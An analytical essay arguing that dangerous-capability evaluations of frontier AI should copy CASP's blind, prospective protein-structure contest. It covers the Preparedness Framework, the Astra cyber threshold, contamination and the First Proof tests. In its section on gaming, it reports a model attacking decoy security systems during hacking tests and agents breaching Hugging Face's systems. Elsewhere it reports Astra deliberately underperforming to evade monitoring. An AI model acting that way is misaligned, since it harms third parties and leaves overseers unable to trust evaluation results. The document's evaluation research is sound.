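# Blind prospective competitions as a model for testing dangerous AI capabilities

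## What dangerous-capability evaluations decide, and why their results are doubted

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could do something seriously harmful, or help a person do it. They typically cover attacks on well-defended computer systems, the making of biological or chemical weapons, and the automation of AI research. Developers, the companies that train and usually run the models, evaluate frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Because the developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and reports the outcome, outsiders have reason to question the results. One possible remedy is to copy a biology contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). Every two years since 1994, research teams in CASP have predicted the structures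 of proteins before those structures became public, and scientists who did not compete have judged the predictions.

### How a test result becomes a decision

Evaluations differ in cost and in the strength of the evidence they provide. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body of AI developers, describes three common kinds. In a relative assessment, the developer compares a new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model it already judged safe to release. In a bottleneck assessment, testers look for a particular skill whose absence holds attackers back, such as the practical laboratory skill a novice would need to make a biological weapon. A threat simulation is more direct and more expensive. Testers ask novices to simulate the steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and the difference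 in success between the two groups is the model's uplift.

Evaluation results matter because developers have promised to act on them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised, or is legally required, to add safeguards or hold back. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes a process in which a company sets its thresholds in advance, commits to particular protections at each one, and is prepared to pause development or release if those protections are not in place. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, calls such promises "if-then commitments" in a call for research proposals. They are attractive because people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on what a company should do if a model reaches a given level.

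OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a current example. OpenAI (2026) still described it in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
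|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human help |
| Cyber security | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal alone |
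| AI self-improvement | The model is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | The model fully automates AI research |
| What the company must do | Secure the model during development, and put sufficient safeguards in place before release | Put safeguards in place during development as well, and halt development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve |

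Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have crossed the threshold. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for slower, more thorough testing, such as attack exercises by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators. The scores alone do not decide the group's conclusion, because the company also weighs other evidence, including how sound the tests were. The group then recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight.

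Evaluation results depend heavily on how hard testers try to draw out a model's best performance with prompts, tools, computing time or further training, a process called elicitation. OpenAI commits to testing with the model's strongest settings and with a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request. Even so, it treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use, since tools and techniques keep improving after the test.

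OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold in the summer of 2026, to a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability, meaning that it could not conclude from testing that Astra lacked it. The company said it was pausing internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules, although it had not established that Astra had the capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this may have been the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the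 latest models meant for release. The company's largest planned training run remained on hold.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. The company concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its new safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

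The sequence roughly follows the framework, and the test result clearly had consequences. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the decisive tests, judged the result, designed the safeguards and judged those too. The 2025 framework did not specify the standard for Critical safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. It announced a revision on 18 August but was still applying the 2025 definition of the threshold on 1 September.

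### Three doubts about the results

Contamination occurs when a model is exposed, in training or development, to test questions, answers or close variants of them. The model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. Astra, for instance, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra still did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory alone is a poor explanation of its lead.

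A second reason for doubt is that developers test their own models and publish the results in a model report, also called a system card. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, is OpenAI's own document, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the research organisation Apollo Research contributed evaluations. Even an honest company can bias the results, because it chooses which tests to run, how much effort to spend on elicitation, when to stop and how to word the conclusion, and each choice can favour the result that suits it. OpenAI has begun to open some of this work to others. In November 2026 it published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company.

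Gaming means raising a score without raising the ability it is meant to measure. Developers can do it by tuning a model to the format of a familiar test, and models can do it themselves. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks in a simulated test environment, without the company's usual safeguards. In 56% of trials, the model went after decoy targets in the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Astra made no such attempts under the same conditions. OpenAI modelled the trials on a real incident in which its agents, while running a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym, compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

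### False alarms and missed dangers

Because of these faults, a test can mislead a developer in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, so that the developer believes a model has a dangerous ability that it lacks. It can also miss a danger, in which case the developer treats a dangerous model as harmless and releases it, or uses it internally, without adequate safeguards.

A false alarm can burden developers and users with unneeded safeguards. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, and expects Astra's safeguards to obstruct some legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems. One company's caution could arguably also make the world less safe. Anthropic, another leading developer, once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. Axios reported that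 Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that a careful developer's pause could let developers with weaker protections take the lead.

A missed danger is usually worse, because the developer can correct a false alarm by testing again and lifting the restrictions, whereas nobody can undo an epidemic or recall a model that strangers have already downloaded. The difference can be put as a simple calculation. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, *F* the cost of unnecessary precautions, and *M* the cost of the harm that follows if the capability goes unnoticed. If precautions would prevent the harm entirely, they are worth taking whenever *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is to say whenever

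*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose that a missed danger would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. The developer should then take precautions unless it can bring the probability of danger below 1%. An evaluation that only makes danger look unlikely does not meet that standard, so "cannot rule out" was a sensible trigger for action in August 2026. The Hugging Face incident is a small example of a missed danger. No monitoring was running on the model responsible. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the explanation of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

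For years the usual argument for releasing a model was that it could not do anything very dangerous. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told the news outlet Transformer that developers implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to make this argument (*The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*). OpenAI could no longer make it about Astra's cyber security capabilities, and defended the model's release by pointing to safeguards and to tests of its behaviour. Developers still rely on low scores when they maintain that a model has not reached a threshold. Coefficient Giving judged that evaluation was not mature enough for its role in if-then commitments, and asked for tests hard enough that a high score would be compelling evidence of danger. A low score on such a test could still be poor evidence that danger is absent.

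Contamination, where a model has seen the test in training, normally raises scores, so its direct effect on a test of dangerous ability is a false alarm. It can also hide a danger, because a developer that suspects memorisation has an excuse to discount a high score, and because a newer, more dangerous model may look no better than an older one that had memorised the answers. In a test of safe behaviour, the direct effect is a missed danger, since a model that has seen the test may have learned only how to pass it.

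### The proposal and its premises

The proposal is to run dangerous-capability evaluations as CASP runs its contest. Organisers would collect unreleased targets, each a single problem such as a program to break into. The test would be blind, meaning entrants (the people, teams or companies whose models are being tested) could not know the reference answers when they submit. Where possible, it would also be prospective, meaning the reference answers would become known only after submission. Assessors who do not compete would score the entries under rules that everyone knew beforehand.

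The argument for this design needs seven premises. Three of them assert that a part of the design removes a fault.

1. **Blind targets remove contamination.** A model cannot have memorised an answer that did not exist, or that its developer could not obtain, when training ended. The premise fails if targets leak or closely resemble old ones.
2. **Outside assessors remove self-reporting bias.** Someone with no stake in the release chooses the measure and reads the result. That person must not depend on the developer for money, for access to the model or for permission to publish.
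3. **Frozen entries and fixed rules remove selective reporting.** A frozen entry is a model or system that the entrant fixes before seeing any target. If the rules also fix the number of attempts and the method of scoring, an entrant cannot try many versions and report the most convenient one.

The other four are conditions on which CASP relies, and all seven have to hold for a low score to reassure anyone.

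4. **Entrants try their best.** A team that predicts proteins wants a high score. A developer whose model scores high on a test of dangerous ability may face delay and expense, so it has a motive to elicit weakly. The model may hold back too: in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) the company reported that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform without detection.
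5. **There is a reference answer for danger.** A reference answer is an independently established result against which assessors score an entry. Laboratories can measure a protein's structure, but they cannot observe how many people a model would have helped to commit an atrocity.
6. **There are enough targets.** In a set of 20 flaws, like the one OpenAI built for Astra, a single success or failure moves the score by five percentage points.
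7. **Results can be published, and in time.** A full account of a successful attack may instruct attackers. Delay carries its own cost: a contest on CASP's two-year cycle would have reported long after OpenAI had made its decision about Astra.

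## How CASP works and whether it curbed overclaiming

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids, known as the sequence, quickly and cheaply. Working out the shape is slower, because researchers may have to grow crystals of the protein and fire X-rays at them, or freeze the protein and image it with an electron microscope. Protein structure prediction is the attempt to calculate the shape from the sequence instead, often using a related protein of known shape as a template.

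By the early 1990s many published methods appeared to predict protein structures well, but they tended to fail when other scientists tried them on other proteins. Researchers had usually checked their methods against structures that were already public, so they could adjust a method, knowingly or not, until it reproduced the known answer, and then report the match as accuracy. John Moult, a computational biologist in Maryland, organised the first CASP with several colleagues in 1994 to test methods on structures that no entrant could look up.

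According to CASP's history of that round, 35 groups submitted over 100 predictions for 33 proteins. Three independent teams judged them. One team took the proteins that had a close relative of known structure, another took those with only a distant relative, and the third took those that entrants had to model from scratch. The results showed that the field was in a poor state. In *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, written after the 2006 round, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) described the earliest from-scratch models as near-random.

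### One target's path through CASP17

In the seventeenth round, CASP17, held in 2026, a laboratory could offer an unpublished structure until 10 July, by web form, by email, or by ticking a box when it deposited the structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive. Under CASP's *Target Submission Instructions*, the laboratory heard within three days whether CASP wanted the target, and then had to keep the structure out of public view until predictions closed, including in papers, preprints, conference abstracts and even pictures on a web page. If the structure was already in the archive, the archive withheld it for eight weeks. In return, CASP invited the laboratory's scientists to co-author papers in the journal issue about the round.

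CASP released targets from late April to the end of July, a few each weekday morning. It posted each sequence on its website and sent it to the registered servers, programs that had to return a model within 72 hours without human help. Expert groups could combine software with their own judgement and usually had two weeks. CASP released each protein complex, in which several chains bind together, in two stages. Entrants first had to work out how many copies of each chain the complex contained, as biologists often must. CASP then gave them the number for a second attempt.

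Two CASP limits on entries guard against selective reporting. CASP's *Questions and Answers* set the normal limit at five models per target. Its *Registration Instructions* normally allowed the same people to enter only one expert group and one server, and CASP could disqualify extra groups whose methods did not really differ.

The laboratory had to deliver its coordinates, the measured positions of the atoms, by 1 September. The Prediction Center at the University of California, Davis, handles the data and calculates standard scores, and the assessors decide what the scores mean. CASP (2026) gives the rules for this stage:

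- Assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge.
- Entrants may not contact assessors directly.
- Entrants must describe their methods in an abstract. Those who do not get no recognition from the assessors and no talk at the conference.
- Assessors may add new measures. Where possible, CASP also scores the results by the previous round's criteria, so that readers can see the effect of any change.

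In 2006 CASP also hid the entrants' names from the assessors until the assessors had presented their findings to each other and to the organisers. Moult and colleagues describe this as standing practice, meant to keep reputations from influencing the rankings.

CASP publishes the predictions and the numerical results on its website. It scheduled the CASP17 release for 29 November, the day before its conference was due to open in Rome. The assessors' papers normally follow in a special issue of the journal *Proteins*.

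### Who knows the structure during the contest

Some CASP targets have already been solved when entrants make their predictions, and others have not. The CASP17 website describes the targets as structures "about to be solved", but Moult and colleagues report that in 2006, when most targets came from large structure-determination projects, the laboratories had solved the structures beforehand. In earlier rounds, CASP lost some targets because the laboratory did not finish in time.

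The organisers do not need to know a target's structure while entrants are predicting it. CASP's *Call for not-yet-released structures as candidates for protein structure predictors*, issued for the 2018 round, told laboratories that CASP did not need to see a structure before its release. In 2026, the coordinates were due a month after CASP released its last target. During the prediction window, the laboratory knows the structure or expects to soon, the archive may hold a copy, and the entrants have only the sequence.

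Every CASP target is therefore meant to be blind, but fewer are strictly prospective, meaning that nobody has the answer yet. For the rest, a few people already know the answer, and the test depends on them keeping it secret, which they sometimes fail to do. Leaks were a particular problem in 2004. In 2006 CASP shortened the usual prediction window to three weeks to reduce them, but it still had to cancel four of its 104 targets because information came out early. The assessors removed three more because the experimental structures were poor.

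### How CASP scores a model

CASP's best-known measure is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and counts the residues, the amino-acid units of the chain, that lie within a set distance of their true positions. It does this for distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). If *P*₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström, and so on, the score is the mean of the four percentages:

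GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

Suppose a model places 40% of its residues within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and 95% within 8. Its score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4 = 68.75 out of 100. The wide outer limits give credit to a model that has the overall fold right, even if many details are wrong.

In 2006 CASP introduced a stricter version, GDT_HA, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If the same model had 15% of its residues within 0.5 ångströms, it would score 48.75. Both scores are correct, but a team free to choose its measure after seeing the results would presumably report the higher one. The requirement to keep old measures beside new ones makes such a choice visible.

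Assessors also have to interpret the scores. For the hardest proteins in 2006, they shortlisted models by GDT_TS and then ranked them by eye.

### A large claim that survived the test

AlphaFold, a program from the company DeepMind, first entered CASP in 2018. It used deep learning, training large neural networks on known protein structures. On the hardest class of targets, those without a usable template, its median GDT_TS was 58.9, compared with 52.5 for the next best group. CASP now describes 2018 as the first round in which entrants computed the folds of most proteins correctly.

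In 2020 a redesigned version, AlphaFold2, reached a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the hardest class. At that level, the remaining differences may be due as much to experimental error as to errors in the model. CASP's organisers concluded that AlphaFold2 had largely solved the problem for single proteins. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) called AlphaFold the biggest AI breakthrough in science to date.

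The scores were so high that the organisers wanted to rule out cheating, so Andrei Lupas, a biologist and one of that year's assessors, set an extra problem. His laboratory had X-ray data on a microbe's membrane protein but had failed for about ten years to work out the protein's structure. With AlphaFold2's model as a guide, the laboratory solved it in about half an hour. Nobody had known the structure beforehand, so a leak could not explain the success.

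Outsiders confirmed a company's claim that would normally invite suspicion, using problems the company had not chosen. This supports the design, because a developer with a real advance would have no reason to enter a test that only ever showed claims to be exaggerated.

### Claims about RNA and DNA

After 2020, researchers tried to repeat the success on nucleic acids such as RNA and DNA. In its 2026 call for targets, CASP mentioned claims that deep learning had solved the problem of computing these molecules' structures, but did not say who had made them. *Accurate RNA 3D structure prediction using a language model-based deep learning approach* (2022) is a milder published example of this optimism, since its title claims accuracy rather than a complete solution.

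CASP added RNA targets in 2022. Forty-two groups submitted models for the 12 targets that contained RNA, and two separate teams of assessors ranked the same four groups at the top. None of the four used deep learning, and the deep learning entries did significantly worse. Twelve targets is a small sample, so the next round, CASP16 in 2024, was a better test.

CASP16 had 42 RNA targets, and the best deep learning methods still did no better on them than traditional ones, according to the organisers' account of the round, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026). When no related structure was available as a template, almost every submission was poor, whatever the method. The best group, Vfold, combined a traditional method with deep learning and did better than AlphaFold3, DeepMind's newer program. The organisers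 think the most likely reason for deep learning's weak results on RNA is a shortage of training data, since the Protein Data Bank holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures.

CASP's public ranking, *RNA Predictions Analysis*, is based on how far each group's model stood above or below the average entry for each target. CASP combines three measures in fixed proportions and adds up the positive results. Vfold came first with a total of 26.4, ahead of a group with 23.1, but was only third on its average per target. Because these scores are relative, the ranking alone does not show that no group did well on the hard targets.

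The other contradiction came from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with over 1,700 teams and 43 unreleased RNA structures. The top three programs scored within statistical error of the CASP16 winners. The best strategy searched for templates and used no deep learning. The researchers then combined several of the contest's strategies into one model, RNAPro, which beat the individual Kaggle programs on the same structures. RNAPro's result is weaker evidence because its designers already knew which strategies had worked on those structures.

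*AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report from July 2026, describes RNAbpFlow, a deep learning model from Virginia Tech. In a blind test on a standard benchmark, RNAbpFlow found the correct structure for 12 of 14 RNA targets, while AlphaFold3 found 8. According to the report, established programs keep some advantage on larger and more complex RNAs. The team planned to enter CASP17.

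CASP has not stopped overclaiming, since optimistic papers about RNA appeared almost thirty years after the first round. But it has made bold claims easy to check and somewhat risky to make, because a public test on new targets is never much more than two years away. It is harder to establish whether researchers claim less than they otherwise would, because nobody has counted inflated claims before and after 1994 or compared protein science with a similar field that lacked such a contest.

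The habit of testing did not spread everywhere either. Moult and colleagues noted in 2007 that physicists working on protein folding still placed less value on rigorous, large-scale tests. CASP had also set aside a day of its previous conference for promising methods that were not yet successful, but it dropped the idea after one entrant complained about "talks about things that don't work".

A blind score can also make results look better than they are, because the meaning of "success" depends on who sets the threshold and for what purpose. CASP16 included a category for small molecules, such as drugs, attached to proteins. Specialists in the field usually count a prediction as a success if its typical error is below 2.5 ångströms. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that a chemist choosing the next compound to make would accept that, and suggest 1 ångström. AlphaFold3's median error was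 just over 1 ångström, so only about half of its results meet the stricter standard.

### The plateau, and why rounds are hard to compare

In CASP16, 110 research groups from 22 countries made more than 128,000 submissions using 200 methods, and 56 laboratories supplied the 101 targets. The organisers concluded that progress seemed to have stalled, for reasons that differed between categories.

For single proteins, scores barely changed between 2022 and 2024 because most were already about as high as experimental error allows. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, also judge single-protein prediction largely solved. For protein complexes, *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the targets were highly challenging and that each group got only about a quarter of those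 right. Complexes of antibodies with the molecules they recognise were especially difficult. Scores for RNA were low and did not improve.

Readers therefore need to know the experimental error to tell whether a flat score means that a method has reached the limit of what the test can measure or has stopped improving well short of it.

The choice of targets makes comparison harder still. In 2026 CASP asked laboratories for structures that current methods get wrong, with the rule of thumb that a structure AlphaFold3 can model well is probably too easy. Hard targets suit a contest meant to drive research forward, but an average score from CASP17 will not measure how well the methods do on ordinary proteins. A lower average than in 2024 could reflect harder targets. Conversely, the assessor of complexes in 2024 suspected that part of that year's small gain came from a slightly easier set of targets.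 Choosing targets on which AlphaFold3 fails may also disadvantage entrants who build on AlphaFold.

One partial remedy is to run the same older program on each new set of targets. If an unchanged program does worse than it did two years earlier, the targets have probably become harder. In CASP16, held in 2024, the organisers compared the entries with public servers running AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3. The two servers had the same median score on single proteins, but AlphaFold2 had more bad failures, scoring at least 10 points lower than AlphaFold3 on seven targets. Testing programs on identical targets can show this kind of improvement, which comparing medians from different years would miss.

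Mao and Yang (2026) report on the CASP17 results in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that cites one of the winners, the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin. According to the center, its joint team with Nankai University came first in several categories, including single proteins, immune complexes and protein complexes overall. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of the structures they produce.

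The report gives rankings but no absolute scores, so it cannot show whether the plateau has ended or whether deep learning has improved on RNA. Answering those questions requires the numerical results and the assessors' papers.

### The conditions CASP enjoys

Groups enter CASP willingly, and their number grew from 35 in 1994 to 253 in 2006. CASP (2026) registered 269 for the 2026 round. The groups with the most accurate models are invited to speak at the conference, and some of the most successful publish papers in the special issue. A high score can make a scientist's career and has no downside for the entrant, so the organizers do not have to worry that a team is hiding its best method. A developer whose model is being tested for dangerous capabilities does not have such a simple incentive to show the model's best performance.

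It also has a physical reference answer, which laboratories can measure without consulting the entrants. The measurements are imperfect, and in CASP16 the predictions were good enough for an assessor to suggest corrections to three of the experimental structures. But the error is usually small compared with the difference between a good prediction and a bad one.

In some of CASP's newer categories, the reference answer is less definite. Some proteins switch between several shapes, and an experiment may capture only some of them, so a prediction that disagrees with the experiment may be wrong or may show a real shape that nobody has yet observed. In another CASP16 challenge, entrants predicted how water and ions arrange themselves around an RNA molecule. The assessors used two independent experiments to estimate how closely any prediction could be expected to agree with the measurements. The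 entries fell well short of that limit, but the assessors could not attribute the whole gap to poor predictions, because the solution's composition and radiation damage might also have contributed. Agreement between predictions and results will be even harder to interpret in tests of dangerous AI capabilities, such as the ability to help a terrorist.

Finally, CASP has a steady supply of harmless targets, with 1,300 over its first sixteen rounds. Laboratories determine these structures for their own research, so CASP pays for none of the experiments and asks only that the laboratories keep the structures confidential for a few weeks. It can publish the predictions and scores in full after each round, because knowing a protein's shape is rarely dangerous. But CASP said in 2026 that good sets of targets had become harder to obtain because it had narrowed its focus to problems current methods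 cannot solve.

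## Targets whose answers are not yet known

Organisers of AI tests in mathematics, software and laboratory science have tried several ways of keeping answers out of a model's reach. Their experience shows that new targets stop a model from reciting answers, but it can still score highly if the targets closely resemble old ones, if the data were carelessly prepared, or if it can search the web during the test.

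### Four designs

The usual precaution is a held-out set of questions, which organisers write, keep private and put to one model after another. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, a paper written at the contest website Kaggle, point out that after the first test, secrecy depends on the developer keeping its promises, because many leading models run only on their developers' computers and organisers have to send the questions there.

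Other organisers use only questions dated after a model's training data ends. LiveBench, a general test of language models, adds new questions every week from sources such as recent news articles and research papers. This works if the developer has correctly reported when the training data ends and the model cannot search the web.

Organisers can also collect new questions and seal them until the test, so that only the people who wrote them know the answers. In a prospective test, nobody knows the answers when entrants submit. CASP uses targets of both kinds.

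| Design | Who has the reference answer at submission | What the design excludes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | The organisers, often for years | Training on a public copy | Earlier tests have shown the questions to developers |
| Questions dated after training | Anyone who looks for it | Recall of the answer from training | The model finds the answer online, or the date is wrong |
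| Sealed questions | The people who wrote them | Recall and web search, while the seal holds | Somebody leaks the answer, or the data contain clues to it |
| Prospective test | Nobody | Recall, web search and leaks of the answer | The wait is long, and some answers never arrive |

None of the four stops a new question from resembling an old one.

### What contamination does to scores

Some of the best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each problem is based on a fault reported in a real program, and the model must change the code to pass tests it cannot see. Developers routinely quoted their scores when they announced new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped doing so in February and urged others to do the same.

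OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem's description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced parts of both the fix and the description.

OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests or descriptions. Some tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. A good programmer would fail such a test, but a model that remembered the original fix could pass it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the model's written reasoning drew on the release notes of a later version of the software.

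The faulty problems also limit how high a model can legitimately score. If the other 418 problems are sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure real improvement. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but did not estimate how many points this added.

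In 2024, a team at Scale AI measured a milder effect using GSM1k, a new test they had modeled on a popular school arithmetic test. Some models did noticeably worse on the new questions, but the strongest models of the time scored about the same on both tests.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, made a similar comparison by date. Their dataset, ProofBench, contains 145 problems from six mathematics competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Three models each wrote a proof for every problem, and experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. Mean and median marks were consistently lower on problems released after a model's training data ended. The researchers suggest that the older problems were in the training data, or that the models perform poorly on unfamiliar problems.

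A simple calculation shows why such a drop is hard to interpret. Let *a* be the share of questions a model can solve unaided and *c* the share whose answers it remembers. If the two are unrelated, its expected score is

score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

A model that can solve half the questions and remembers a fifth of the answers will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, and it will score 50% on new questions of equal difficulty. But a model that remembers nothing can show the same drop if the new questions are harder. In ProofBench, the average mark was 3.09 on the Putnam, a contest for university students, and 1.26 on the test that selects the American olympiad team, so a different mix of contests in the later years could lower the average without any contamination.

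CASP's check with an older program would help here too. If a model trained before either question set existed also does worse on the newer set, the questions have probably become harder.

### Sealed questions in mathematics

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), each question's contributor had already solved it in roughly five pages or less, and nobody had posted the answer online or presented it in a talk. Anyone could try the questions with any model and unlimited web access.

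The test's secrecy was good but imperfect. The mathematicians had tried about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI before choosing ten. They had switched off data sharing, but Google still kept such queries for three days and OpenAI for 30. Both companies therefore held some of the questions, though not the answers, for a short time before or around the test.

According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the models together solved at least six of the ten problems. The organisers could hardly check some of the solutions, and in some cases could not tell how much of the work a mathematician had done. Scientific American reported that the companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models. Because the answers were sealed, the models could not have recalled them, but nobody could say exactly what had produced the results.

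The organisers of the second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), ran the systems themselves. They accepted only public models or harnesses built on them. A harness is software that calls a model many times and has it check and combine its own work. Problem contributors agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI system, except through a service that kept no data. The organisers used such a service to try the candidate problems on several models, and dropped two after the models pointed to published results that almost answered them.

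| | First batch (February 2026) | Second batch (June 2026) | Third batch (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the human proof | Roughly 5 pages or less | At most 8 pages | At most 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | The organisers | The organisers |
| Systems tested | Open to anyone | 4 | 5 |
| Who judged the solutions | Mathematicians in an online discussion | About 30 expert referees | About 30 expert referees |
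| Problems solved by at least one system | At least 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

First Proof (2026) announced the third set of results on 14 October. ProofCouncil, an academic harness that calls models from several companies, solved nine problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. In the second batch, ProofCouncil and OpenAI's entry had each solved two fewer. Their costs also fell, to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for OpenAI's model. The batches contained different problems, so part of the rise could come from an easier set, although the organisers had allowed longer proofs.

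The third batch also included the contest's first system based on an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) identifies it as Humanize, a harness built on the Chinese model Kimi K3. It solved none of the problems, and reviewers found it generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. In May, the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models lagged about four months behind the leading models on general benchmarks.

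Familiar tests may therefore have made open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they were, as would happen if contamination affected them more than frontier models. But open-weight models may instead be especially weak at research mathematics, or Humanize may be a poor harness. Results from one system on ten problems are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

### New targets that resemble old ones

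Richard Schwartz, a geometer at Brown University, supplied a problem for the second batch that closely resembled his own published work. He had proved how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still be twisted and joined at the ends to make a Möbius band. For First Proof he moved the question to a different class of mathematical maps, so that no theorem in his paper applied directly. Three of the four systems solved it, all by translating his earlier proof. Several reused his terms and labels without citing him.

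Before the test, Schwartz had written that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but someone who did not know it might need years. The systems could not have memorised the answer, but they had access to the hard idea.

A model may be able to solve a target by adapting a published method for a similar one, even if the target's own answer is not yet known. Such a target would be a poor test of whether the model can invent new mathematics, but in a test of dangerous capabilities, adapting a published method may be the ability that matters. An attacker who wants to break into a company's computers does not care whether the model invented the technique or took it from an old report about similar software. Removing every target that resembles a known one could therefore hide a real danger.

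Originality matters for some capability thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber security includes new kinds of attack, so success by adapting a known method is weak evidence that a model has met that part of the definition. Before the test, assessors could ask experts how closely each target resembles published work, as First Proof asked its problem authors, and then report scores separately by degree of resemblance.

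Using unsolved problems does not rule out contamination. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical problems that were open in August 2026. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so the test needed no reference answers. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) and four other systems solved none. The researchers say contamination remains because a solution may already be in the literature, unnoticed, or a model may assemble one from known results. Experts can also find it hard to tell how much of a proof is new.

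Automatic checking also removes the wait for an answer, the usual drawback of a prospective test. A cybersecurity test could use the same approach, since a computer can often confirm that a break-in worked.

### Contests whose answers arrive later

The Konwinski Prize, also called the K Prize, was an attempt to repeat SWE-bench with problems that no entrant could have seen. Konwinski (2024), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, offered $1 million to the first open-source AI system to solve 90% of the problems. In March 2025, Konwinski counted 616 teams in the first round (*K Prize round one closed; what's next*, 2025). The organisers started collecting the test problems only then. According to Sculley and colleagues, the entries stayed frozen for three months while programmers reported new faults on GitHub.

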